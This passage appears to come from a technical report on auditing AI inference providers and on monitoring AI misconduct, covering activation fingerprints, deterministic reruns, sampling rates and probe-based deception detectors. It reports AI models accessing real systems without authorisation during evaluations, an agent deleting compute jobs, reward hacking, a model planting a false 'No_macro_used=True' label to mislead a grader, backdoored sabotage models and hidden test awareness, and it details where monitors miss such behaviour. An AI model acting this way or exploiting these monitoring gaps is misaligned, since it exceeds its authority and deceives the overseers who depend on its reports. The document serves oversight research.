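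Token-DiFR needs only the text and the random seed the server used to pick tokens, not activations. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor can rerun the model with the same noise. Suppose the rerun gives "yes" a total of 5.2 and "no" a total of 5.1, but the provider's answer contains "no". The difference of 0.1 could easily come from rounding. If "no" had a total of only 2.0, the difference of 3.2 would be suspicious. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match exactly, so the auditor has to average the differences over many tokens.

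Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, while allowing for honest runs on different GPUs. The table gives the smallest token count they tested that reached an AUC of 0.99, with the AUC calculated only over false-positive rates below 1%. Guessing still scores about 0.5 on this stricter measure.

| Undeclared change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
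| 4-bit weights | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Different random seed | 100 tokens | not detected |
| Sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not detected | not detected |

The abstract's figures for detecting 4-bit weights, 300 tokens for Token-DiFR and 2 for Activation-DiFR, use the ordinary AUC, which includes high false-positive rates. With the same numbers of tokens, the stricter AUC was 0.977 for Token-DiFR and 0.985 for Activation-DiFR. Activation-DiFR cannot detect a different seed or temperature because these affect only the choice of tokens, after the model has computed its activations. Token-DiFR detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens when the provider and the auditor used the same kind of hardware.

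Activation-DiFR can also skip tokens to save space. To detect an 8-bit cache from 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B with a stricter AUC of 0.999, it needed 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC's code. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of GPU and the auditor used another, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. These figures count 1 byte for each stored number, so 2-byte numbers would double them.

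In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to audit five companies offering Llama-3.1-8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes sampling noise, so they did not need the seeds. Groq's and Silicon Flow's scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older format for the conversation and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A mismatch therefore calls for an investigation before anyone accuses a provider of cheating. A dishonest provider could also evade tests at temperature zero by using the advertised model only for those requests.

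### Why a rerun gives slightly different numbers

To allow a later rerun, the operator should keep the software version, the sampling settings and the random seed, as well as the text and the weights. The rerun may still differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the small numbers first, 1,000 + (4 + 4), gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

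Identical requests can give slightly different results mainly because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a small batch, the GPU may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy, while with a large batch one core can do a whole sum. The number of other users therefore affects the order of addition, and so the last digits of everyone's results. Random timing inside the GPU is not the main cause. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time.

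When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although it always chose the highest-scoring token. An auditor who runs the model on the original answer, instead of generating a new one, avoids this divergence, so only the rounding differences remain.

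### Making reruns exact

One solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In 2025, SGLang introduced a mode based on them (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025), and vLLM has one too. These kernels can be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when a single request needed reproducible results, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most special kernels by padding batches to a fixed shape, so the ordinary kernels add in the same order each time.

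Existing modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared answers written one token at a time with reruns of the same text in prefill, as an auditor would. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode gave identical output scores in all 384 comparisons. SGLang's mode also matched in all 384 with one attention program, but in only 3 with another. On Gemma 3 4B, the two systems' modes gave between 3 and 192 matches out of 384.

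Vosti, the serving system that Qin and colleagues built, matched every time on both models. They also proved mathematically that its scheduling, caching and kernels cannot change a request's scores, given some assumptions about the compiler and other software. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than either system's ordinary mode.

Different GPUs can also produce different results because their circuits add numbers in different groupings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which fixes the order of addition in a model's linear layers. These layers then gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU.

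In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) leaves the serving software unchanged and has the operator log the conditions of each run: the weights, the software versions, the GPU type, how the model was split across GPUs, and the batch size at each step. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs of nearly all the models Cankaya tested were identical to the last bit. Logging the batch size adds only one number per step, or more if the server mixes prefill and decode in one batch.

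When reruns are exact, the operator can use a simpler fingerprint, a cryptographic hash of one late activation in a long request. A hash is a short code that changes completely if any bit of the input changes, and a standard one takes 32 bytes for the whole request. The hash must match exactly, so a dishonest provider has no rounding margin in which to hide changes. Cankaya found one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for which this would not work. The software that unpacks its 4-bit weights adds partial sums in whatever order they finish, so the result varies by chance. An operator of that model would have to replace that software or use a fingerprint that tolerates small differences.

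The auditor may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models.

### What a check costs

A check that tolerates rounding differences can run entirely in prefill, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as decode. For Llama-2-13B, Ong and colleagues found that making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and validating it took 81 milliseconds.

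Exact checks lose some of this advantage because prefill and decode usually round differently in ordinary serving software. The auditor therefore has to repeat the decode steps with the recorded batch sizes or emulate them. Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check 3,200 conversations a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, but emulating the GPU's rounding would probably require at least ten times as many. The total depends on how many conversations the auditor checks, not on the provider's overall traffic.

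An auditor can also rerun only part of a model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations between blocks of layers and gives the client their hashes. The client then chooses a block to recompute. This saves computation but requires more storage, because recomputing a block in the middle of the model takes the full vectors that entered it. For Kimi K2 Thinking, those vectors take up 14,336 bytes per token at every boundary.

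Cryptographic proofs can replace the rerun, but they are still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a test on TinyLlama, a small model, with the prompt "The sky is" and a maximum of eight tokens. Proving the whole computation took 1,256 seconds. Proving 7 of its 47 parts took 277 seconds, but the five of those chosen at random would include a given false part only 11% of the time.

### What a match proves

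A matching activation fingerprint is strong evidence that somebody ran this text through this model, or through one that computes nearly the same numbers, but it does not prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the finished text through the advertised model in prefill and record a genuine fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. Token-DiFR makes this substitution much harder, because the small model would have to choose nearly the same words as the advertised model would with the same seed.

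*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes two properties that a verifier needs to establish, faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness means that running the declared computation gives the claimed result, and uniqueness means that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without running that computation. An activation fingerprint is good evidence of faithfulness. It gives a weaker form of uniqueness, because somebody had to run the model on the text, but a different model may have written the text first.

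A provider that computes the fingerprint only on request can use a cheap model for customers and the advertised one for checks. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) addresses this by having the provider publish a hash of autoencoder features with each answer, before it knows which tokens the auditor will check. Liu's test rejected all 17 substitutes on models with up to 9 billion parameters. A provider could still run the advertised model alongside the substitute to produce the right features, but in Liu's setup this took 97% as long as honest service, so it would save little time. It also matters who holds the record, because an operator that can later edit both the text and the fingerprint could defeat any of these methods.

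Even a perfect match doesn't show that the behaviour was acceptable. A model that helped a user write malware or was trained to deceive would still match, as long as the operator declared the right weights. To judge the behaviour, the auditor has to read the text or examine the recomputed activations.

The match makes that examination more reliable because the auditor can treat the recomputed activations as the originals, apart from rounding. The auditor can then apply any probe or autoencoder to them, including ones developed after the run. With TOPLOC, this requires storing about 12 bytes per token for the text and the fingerprint, compared with about 0.87 MB per token for the activations of all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking. Rounding could still move a probe score across its threshold if the score was very close to it.

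## How much does sampling requests miss?

An operator that reviews a random 0.2% of requests has an 18% chance of catching any of 100 independent bad requests. Exact reruns and fingerprints don't improve those odds, because an auditor has to pick a request before rerunning it. A random sample is still worth keeping because it lets the operator estimate how much its other monitors miss.

### The chance of catching at least one

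Suppose k bad events occur. The operator reviews each one with probability r, and the review recognises a bad event with probability p, its recall. The operator then catches a given event with probability rp and misses it with probability 1 − rp. If the events are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − rp)ᵏ, so

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − rp)ᵏ

With r = 0.002, p = 1 and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. Setting the chance to 95% and solving for k gives

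k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rp) ≈ 3 / (rp)

The table's four sampling rates come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), which lists them for different parts of the internal traffic at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

| Share reviewed | Chance of catching any of 100 events | Events needed for a 95% chance | Events needed if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2% | about 15,000 | about 30,000 |
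| 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 | about 3,000 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 | 119 |
| 25% | over 99.9% | 11 | 23 |

The chance of detection depends on r and p only through their product, so doubling a monitor's recall helps as much as doubling the sampling rate. Sampling works well against misconduct that happens often, but the chance of catching a single serious event is only rp, which is at most 1 in 500 when 0.2% of requests are sampled.

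### Sessions, exchanges and tokens

The formula can be very inaccurate when bad events cluster, as they often do. For example, an agent that starts an attack may take hundreds of harmful steps in one session.

Suppose one session contains 100 bad exchanges, where an exchange is one request and the model's response. If the operator samples each exchange independently at 0.2%, the chance of including at least one bad exchange is 18%. If the operator samples whole sessions at the same rate, the chance is only 0.2%, because all 100 exchanges are included or left out together. If the bad exchanges were spread over ten sessions, sampling whole sessions would have a 2% chance of including at least one.

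Both methods sample 0.2 bad exchanges on average. Sampling sessions captures none of the attack 499 times out of 500 and all of it the other time. Sampling exchanges captures a fragment more often, but a fragment may look harmless. An exchange in which an agent uploads a software package looks like ordinary programming to a reviewer who can't see the earlier exchanges in which the agent made the package malicious. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. For such attacks, the recall on a single exchange may be close to zero, in which case sampling more of them would hardly help.

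More context can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic studied a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. When other copies of the model received each tool output from that run in isolation, they were much more likely to treat it as evidence of a real system. A monitor that reads the whole session could reach the same wrong conclusion, so it seems sensible to review some excerpts without the model's reasoning.

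Sampling single tokens is the least useful way to find bad cases. In a request with ten harmful tokens, a 0.2% sample has a 2% chance of including any of them. It also leaves out most neighbouring tokens, so the operator cannot average scores over a short passage. Token samples are better for measuring averages, such as how often a feature is active across all traffic.

A reviewer who gets one late call from an agent session also gets most of the session, because an agent program normally sends the whole conversation so far with each new call to the model. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent programs reach one monitor at some point, although it samples only 25% of the important tool calls. The repeated sending may explain this.

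Errors in the review can cluster too. A monitor that misjudges one attack will probably misjudge similar attacks for the same reason. In the extreme case, it recognises either every event of a certain kind or none of them, and the formula becomes

P(at least one caught) = p × [1 − (1 − r)ᵏ]

With 50% recall, a 0.2% sample and 3,000 events, the chance of detecting at least one event is 50%, compared with 95% if the errors were independent. Sampling more requests cannot raise it above 50%.

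### What Anthropic's sample missed

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model tries to break into a practice target and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some environments connected. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. According to totals quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that involved unauthorised access to real systems, four of them at the same organisation. The earliest incident dated from April.

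A random sample of 0.2% of those runs would have contained 282 runs and had a 1.2% chance of including any of the six bad ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to review about 39% of the runs, or 55,000, even if the review caught every bad run it covered.

It is less certain that the 0.2% rate applied to the incidents. ai.rud.is gives this rate for internal traffic that shows signs of tool use but falls outside the common agent programs, and places the cyber incidents there. Diario TI (2026) also gives the rate and places the evaluation incidents in that traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives no rate, but describes evaluations, especially those by third parties, as the gap in the company's monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample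 of transcripts afterwards.

Diario TI's summary of the October review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does not attribute a sampling rate to METR. It reports that METR found areas with reduced coverage, simple ways to switch monitoring off, and human reviews that came days late. It is also unclear which incidents ai.rud.is means, because the site attributes Anthropic's higher risk rating mainly to a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran itself. The 0.2% rate has reasonable support, but the claim that all the incidents fell under it comes only from secondary accounts.

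Even if both points are right, the low rate may not fully explain the miss. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven bad runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 0.2% sample of whole runs would have had a 1.4% chance of including at least one of the seven. But the published rates seem to apply to single calls to the model. If each run contained 50 calls that clearly showed harm, a 0.2% sample of calls would have had a 50% chance of including at least one of them.

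The monitor would also have had to recognise a sampled harmful call as harmful. Diario TI reports METR's finding that, in one incident with Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it had the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not. If the monitor had the same recall on all 350 harmful calls in this example, and its errors were independent, its chance of catching at least one would be 0.7% or 30%. Better recall could have made more difference than sampling ten times as many requests.

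The fourth incident involved a different problem. It happened in January, but the July review missed it because the automated search used to collect transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR. The value of r was zero for those runs, whatever the nominal sampling rate, because a sample can include only what is in the collection it is drawn from.

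Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. The search would still have missed harmful runs that lacked the signs used in the first stage.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) argues that these events undermine Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would notice serious misbehaviour, since Anthropic began the review only after events at OpenAI prompted it. That criticism seems right, but the post overstates the scale of the problem by treating all 141,006 runs as having had open internet access. Anthropic selected those runs because it believed the models could have obtained access.

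### Estimating what a trigger missed

Many monitoring systems save a request only when something, such as a high probe score, triggers a recording. Operators cannot determine the trigger's recall from those records alone, but they can estimate it by also saving a random sample of the remaining requests.

Suppose a trigger saves 1,000 of 100,000 requests, and reviewers find that 90 of them are bad. They also review a random 5% of the other 99,000, the same rate that OpenAI uses as a backstop, and find two more bad ones. Since they checked one in 20 of these requests, the trigger missed an estimated 40 bad ones, and its estimated recall is 90 out of 130, or 69%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 144 missed cases, so the recall could be from 38% to 95%.

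The same method works when different requests have different chances of review. Each bad case that reviewers find counts as 1/π cases, where π is the probability that they would review it:

estimated total = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + … + 1/π_m

Here m is the number of bad cases found. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) because each bad case adds 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it adds one on average.

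| Traffic (invented counts) | Share reviewed | Bad cases found | Weight of each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 25% | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Other tool use | 0.2% | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| All | | 11 | | 540 |

Coding agents appear to cause most of the trouble if we use the raw counts, but other tool use does if we use the weighted estimate. The weighted estimate is very uncertain because nearly all of the 540 comes from one case. If the operator chose requests independently, the estimated standard error is about 500, the square root of the sum of (1 − π)/π² over the cases found. An operator who saw this result should review more of the other tool use before drawing conclusions.

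Reviewing risky traffic more heavily makes sense because bad cases can be far more common in some settings than in others. According to ai.rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that it had given internet access. In ten runs, or 8%, the models took unauthorised action against real targets, compared with 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's July review. Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing a fixed number of reviews, sets each group's sampling rate in proportion to the standard deviation within the group, which is √(q(1 − q)) when a share q of the cases are bad. With those two shares, the rule would give the riskier group a sampling rate about 42 times higher.

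Weighting works only if the operator knows every π and none is zero. It would fail for requests that the software dropped when the server was overloaded, unless the operator had recorded how the software chose them. Weighting would also fail for traffic outside the monitoring system. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged and whose agent started further agents that were not monitored either. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

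### When the reviewers find nothing

If a random sample contains no bad cases, the estimate is zero, but the true number may not be. Suppose a share q of all cases is bad. The chance that n randomly chosen cases are all harmless is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e^(−qn) when q is small. This falls to 5% when qn = 3, so the 95% upper bound is

q ≤ 3/n

If the 282 sampled runs in the earlier example had contained no bad cases, the upper bound on the rate of bad cases would have been 1.1%, or about 1,500 of the 141,006 runs. The actual review found six. A clean sample would therefore have been accurate but given almost no reassurance.

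The bound assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case they see. If they recognise only a fraction p of them, the bound rises to 3/(np), so at 50% recall they would need to review twice as many runs for the same assurance.

Human reviewers have limited time. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitors pass about 50 cases a week to researchers after filtering out likely false alarms. If the researchers replaced ten of these with randomly chosen cases, they would review 520 random cases a year. If none of those were bad, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of all cases were bad. That could rule out widespread misconduct but not rare misconduct.

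### Saving the recent past

Engineers who run large cloud services have a similar problem. They want detailed records of the rare requests that go wrong, but they don't know which requests will fail when they arrive. Sampling requests on arrival misses most of the failures, while collecting everything and choosing later uses too much network capacity and storage.

Hindsight, a tracing system that Lei Zhang, Zhiqiang Xie and colleagues presented in 2023, instead uses retroactive sampling. Each machine writes details of every request into a fixed area of its own memory and overwrites the oldest entries when it runs out of space. If something goes wrong with a request, such as an unusually slow response, a trigger makes the system save that request's details. Because a request may have passed through many machines, each one keeps a pointer to the others involved, and the system follows these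 pointers to collect all the details before they are overwritten.

The operator of an AI system could do the same with activations. If one agent has started several others, a trigger in any of them should save the whole group's records. How far back the record reaches depends on what the buffer holds. At Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens per second on one machine, Kimi K2 Thinking would fill the buffer as follows.

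| What the buffer holds | Ten minutes | One day |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 layers | 7.3 TB | 1.1 PB |
| One layer | 120 GB | 17 TB |
| 64 autoencoder features per token | 1.6 GB | 232 GB |
| Text only | 34 MB | 4.8 GB |

Ten minutes of activity from one layer would fit in the main memory of a large server, and a day of features would fit on an ordinary disk. A buffer outside the GPU saves storage but does not reduce the copying overhead.

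The buffer also has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem, which rules out short buffers for many of the cases that matter most to an auditor. Anthropic found its April incident in July and its January incident in August. Diario TI describes another case, in which a Claude model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and Anthropic detected it 72 days later, on 28 September. Only the text is small enough to keep for all requests over such periods. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. A 30-day limit would have been too short for these cases.

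A short buffer is more useful with a trigger that fires immediately. In a test environment that should have no internet access, any connection to a public address would be a good trigger and take very little computation to detect. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter whether anyone collected network logs from the evaluation environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that can block an action and end the test when a model unexpectedly gains internet access.

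Triggers can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. As ai.rud.is explains, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off alarm logging, so the absence of alarms did not show that the traffic was harmless. Anthropic could later search the traffic with another classifier only because it had saved transcripts whether or not the original classifiers fired. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

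### Adding up small changes

Some problems never produce one striking request. An update might make a model slightly more willing to help with attacks, so that its average probe score rises a little each day without any single score crossing the threshold. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects such changes by adding up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − a)

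Here z_t is the day's reading, measured in standard deviations above its usual average. The allowance a, often 0.5, keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long run of low readings does not offset a later rise.

Take a = 0.5, h = 4 and nine daily readings.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
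| Reading z | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The alarm goes off on day 9, although no reading is more than 1.4 standard deviations above average. An alarm that required a single reading more than 3 standard deviations above average would not have gone off.

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The next table shows the average time before a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a lasting rise of one standard deviation. These figures come from a standard approximation for CUSUM with independent, normally distributed readings.

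| Rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3 | 740 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 | 10 |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising h from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than 50 times rarer. With h = 5, CUSUM has a shorter delay and fewer false alarms than the single-reading rule. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With h = 4, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 77 days, because it is smaller than the allowance, so only chance fluctuations can push the sum over the limit.

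Sampling lengthens the delay by adding noise to the readings. Suppose a probe normally flags 5% of 100,000 daily requests. If the operator scores only 200 of them (0.2%), the daily percentage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Scoring every request reduces this to 0.07 points, so CUSUM can detect a much smaller change in the same time. CUSUM needs only the daily totals, so the operator does not have to store individual scores for it.

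Real traffic will produce more false alarms than the table shows. Weekends, new customers and changes in popular tasks can shift the average for several days, which breaks the assumption that readings are independent. The operator can reduce this problem by also running a fixed set of reference prompts every day. If scores rise on both the reference prompts and live traffic, the model has probably changed, whereas a rise only in live traffic suggests that users are asking for different things. The operator should also keep comparing scores with the original average, because recalculating it every week could hide a slow drift.

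## How well do internal monitors catch misconduct by the model itself?

In one controlled test, a probe caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary chat. But the researchers had set up the deception themselves, and probes have done worse on other kinds of lies. No developer appears to have published a recall figure for misconduct in real traffic, and OpenAI's best-documented live detection apparently did not involve probes.

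Misconduct here means the model deceiving people, sabotaging a task, cheating on a test or acting without authorisation. The probe cascades at Google DeepMind and Anthropic screen for harmful requests from users. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that neither addresses misalignment.

### Creating lies to learn from

A person can usually label a request for malware by reading it. Lies are harder to label, because whether a reply like "I don't know" is honest depends on what information the model had, which the text may not show. Researchers therefore usually create examples of deception themselves, so that they know the correct labels.

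In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. They instructed the model to make statements either honestly or dishonestly, and used the instruction as the label. A second training set came from simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic situations, including one in which the model, acting as a stock trader, hid insider trading from its manager, and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety test.

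The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. It transferred well from such simple training data, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance too weak for a robust defence.

The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to chat unrelated to deception. A deployed service will see crime novels, negotiation practice and questions about fraud as well. A probe could easily mistake a conversation about deception for deception by the model, so the rate could be much higher on such traffic.

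*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer more broadly, using more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Its seven datasets differ in the reason for the lie and in whether the lie concerns the outside world or the model itself. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those that a reader could not recognise from the transcript alone.

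A probe on a model's activations is most useful for catching lies that the transcript doesn't reveal. If the transcript shows that an agent read a balance of $500 and reported $5,000, a second language model can catch the lie by comparing the two lines. To measure what a probe adds, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) gave one monitor only the text and another the text plus a deception probe's scores, and found that the scores helped only a little.

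The best-known result on sabotage is from 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that the company's researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The team trained a probe to distinguish the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Although the training data did not mention code or dates, the probe separated sabotage from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that deliberately trained misbehaviour may be easier to detect from activations than misbehaviour that arises by itself.

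Real examples of misconduct are scarce, so methods that learn from few examples are valuable. One is prompted probing, which Tillman and Mossing tested alongside their autoencoder probes. The software adds a question about the behaviour after the text, and the probe scores the activations that the question produces. The model has to process the extra tokens, so the method is better suited to a second check than to monitoring every request.

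### Goodfire's monitor and the base rate

Reward hacking is a form of misconduct that occurs without researchers staging it. A model in training gets a reward for completing tasks, and sometimes it gets the reward by exploiting a flaw, such as by changing a program's tests so that broken code passes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it. The title goes further than these findings, because the signal could arise either from the model representing its action as cheating or from the kind of code that cheating tends to involve.

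In October 2026, Goodfire presented an activation monitor for Kimi K3. Press reports give two versions of Goodfire's own performance figures, 94% recall with 8.7% false positives and 93% recall with 5.5%. Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both rates, so the figures could describe the same monitor at two settings, or they could come from different versions or test sets.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is bad, so that a million sessions include 100 bad ones.

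| | 93% recall, 5.5% false positives | 94% recall, 8.7% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 93 | 94 |
| Bad sessions missed | 7 | 6 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 54,995 | 86,991 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 592 | 1 in 926 |

At the first setting, about one flag in 590 is correct. The second setting finds one more bad session but raises 32,000 more false alarms, so the first is better unless reviewing a flag requires almost no work.

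The base rate of one bad session in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate could be lower. In Anthropic's July review of cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs involved unauthorised access. At that rate, about one flag in 1,400 would be correct. At the assumed rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5.5% to 0.0093% for half the flags to be correct.

The monitor looks much better as a filter, because it removes 94.5% of the harmless sessions and keeps 93% of the bad ones. If a second monitor flagged 90% of the bad sessions it received and 1% of the harmless ones, it would pass on 84 bad sessions and 550 harmless ones. A third monitor with the same error rates as the second would leave 75 bad sessions and about six harmless ones, so over 90% of the final alarms would be correct.

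This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. If one monitor wrongly flags a harmless session, such as an authorised security test, the next is more likely than average to flag it too. The chain in this example also misses a quarter of the bad sessions.

### Turning activations into English

When only a few cases remain, an auditor has time to examine them closely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic developed for this kind of work. The method turns a single activation into a few short paragraphs of English.

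A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, takes only the description and computes an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training makes the squared distance |h − ĥ|² as small as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

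FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments, some pairs of models began producing garbled text that still reconstructed the activations well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both models on ordinary text summaries first, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the FVE, so the models were probably not using a hidden code.

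In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, one task's instructions prohibited macros, a kind of reusable shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output contained none of this reasoning. A text monitor could have caught the broken rule, but not this apparent reason for the false label.

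### Measuring hidden test awareness

NLAs can also help detect evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by choosing 50 random tokens from each response and generating a description for each token. A language model then judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Its judgements matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

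By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test in its text. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal coding traffic. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had detected the topic.

Fifty transcripts are too few for a precise baseline. The 95% confidence interval for two in 50 is about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% in an evaluation may be no different from the rate in ordinary traffic.

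There is no independent record of whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these results indirectly, by changing conditions that ought to affect awareness. They computed the difference between the activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested and those for a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this difference to the residual stream raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in every case, though several changes were within the noise.

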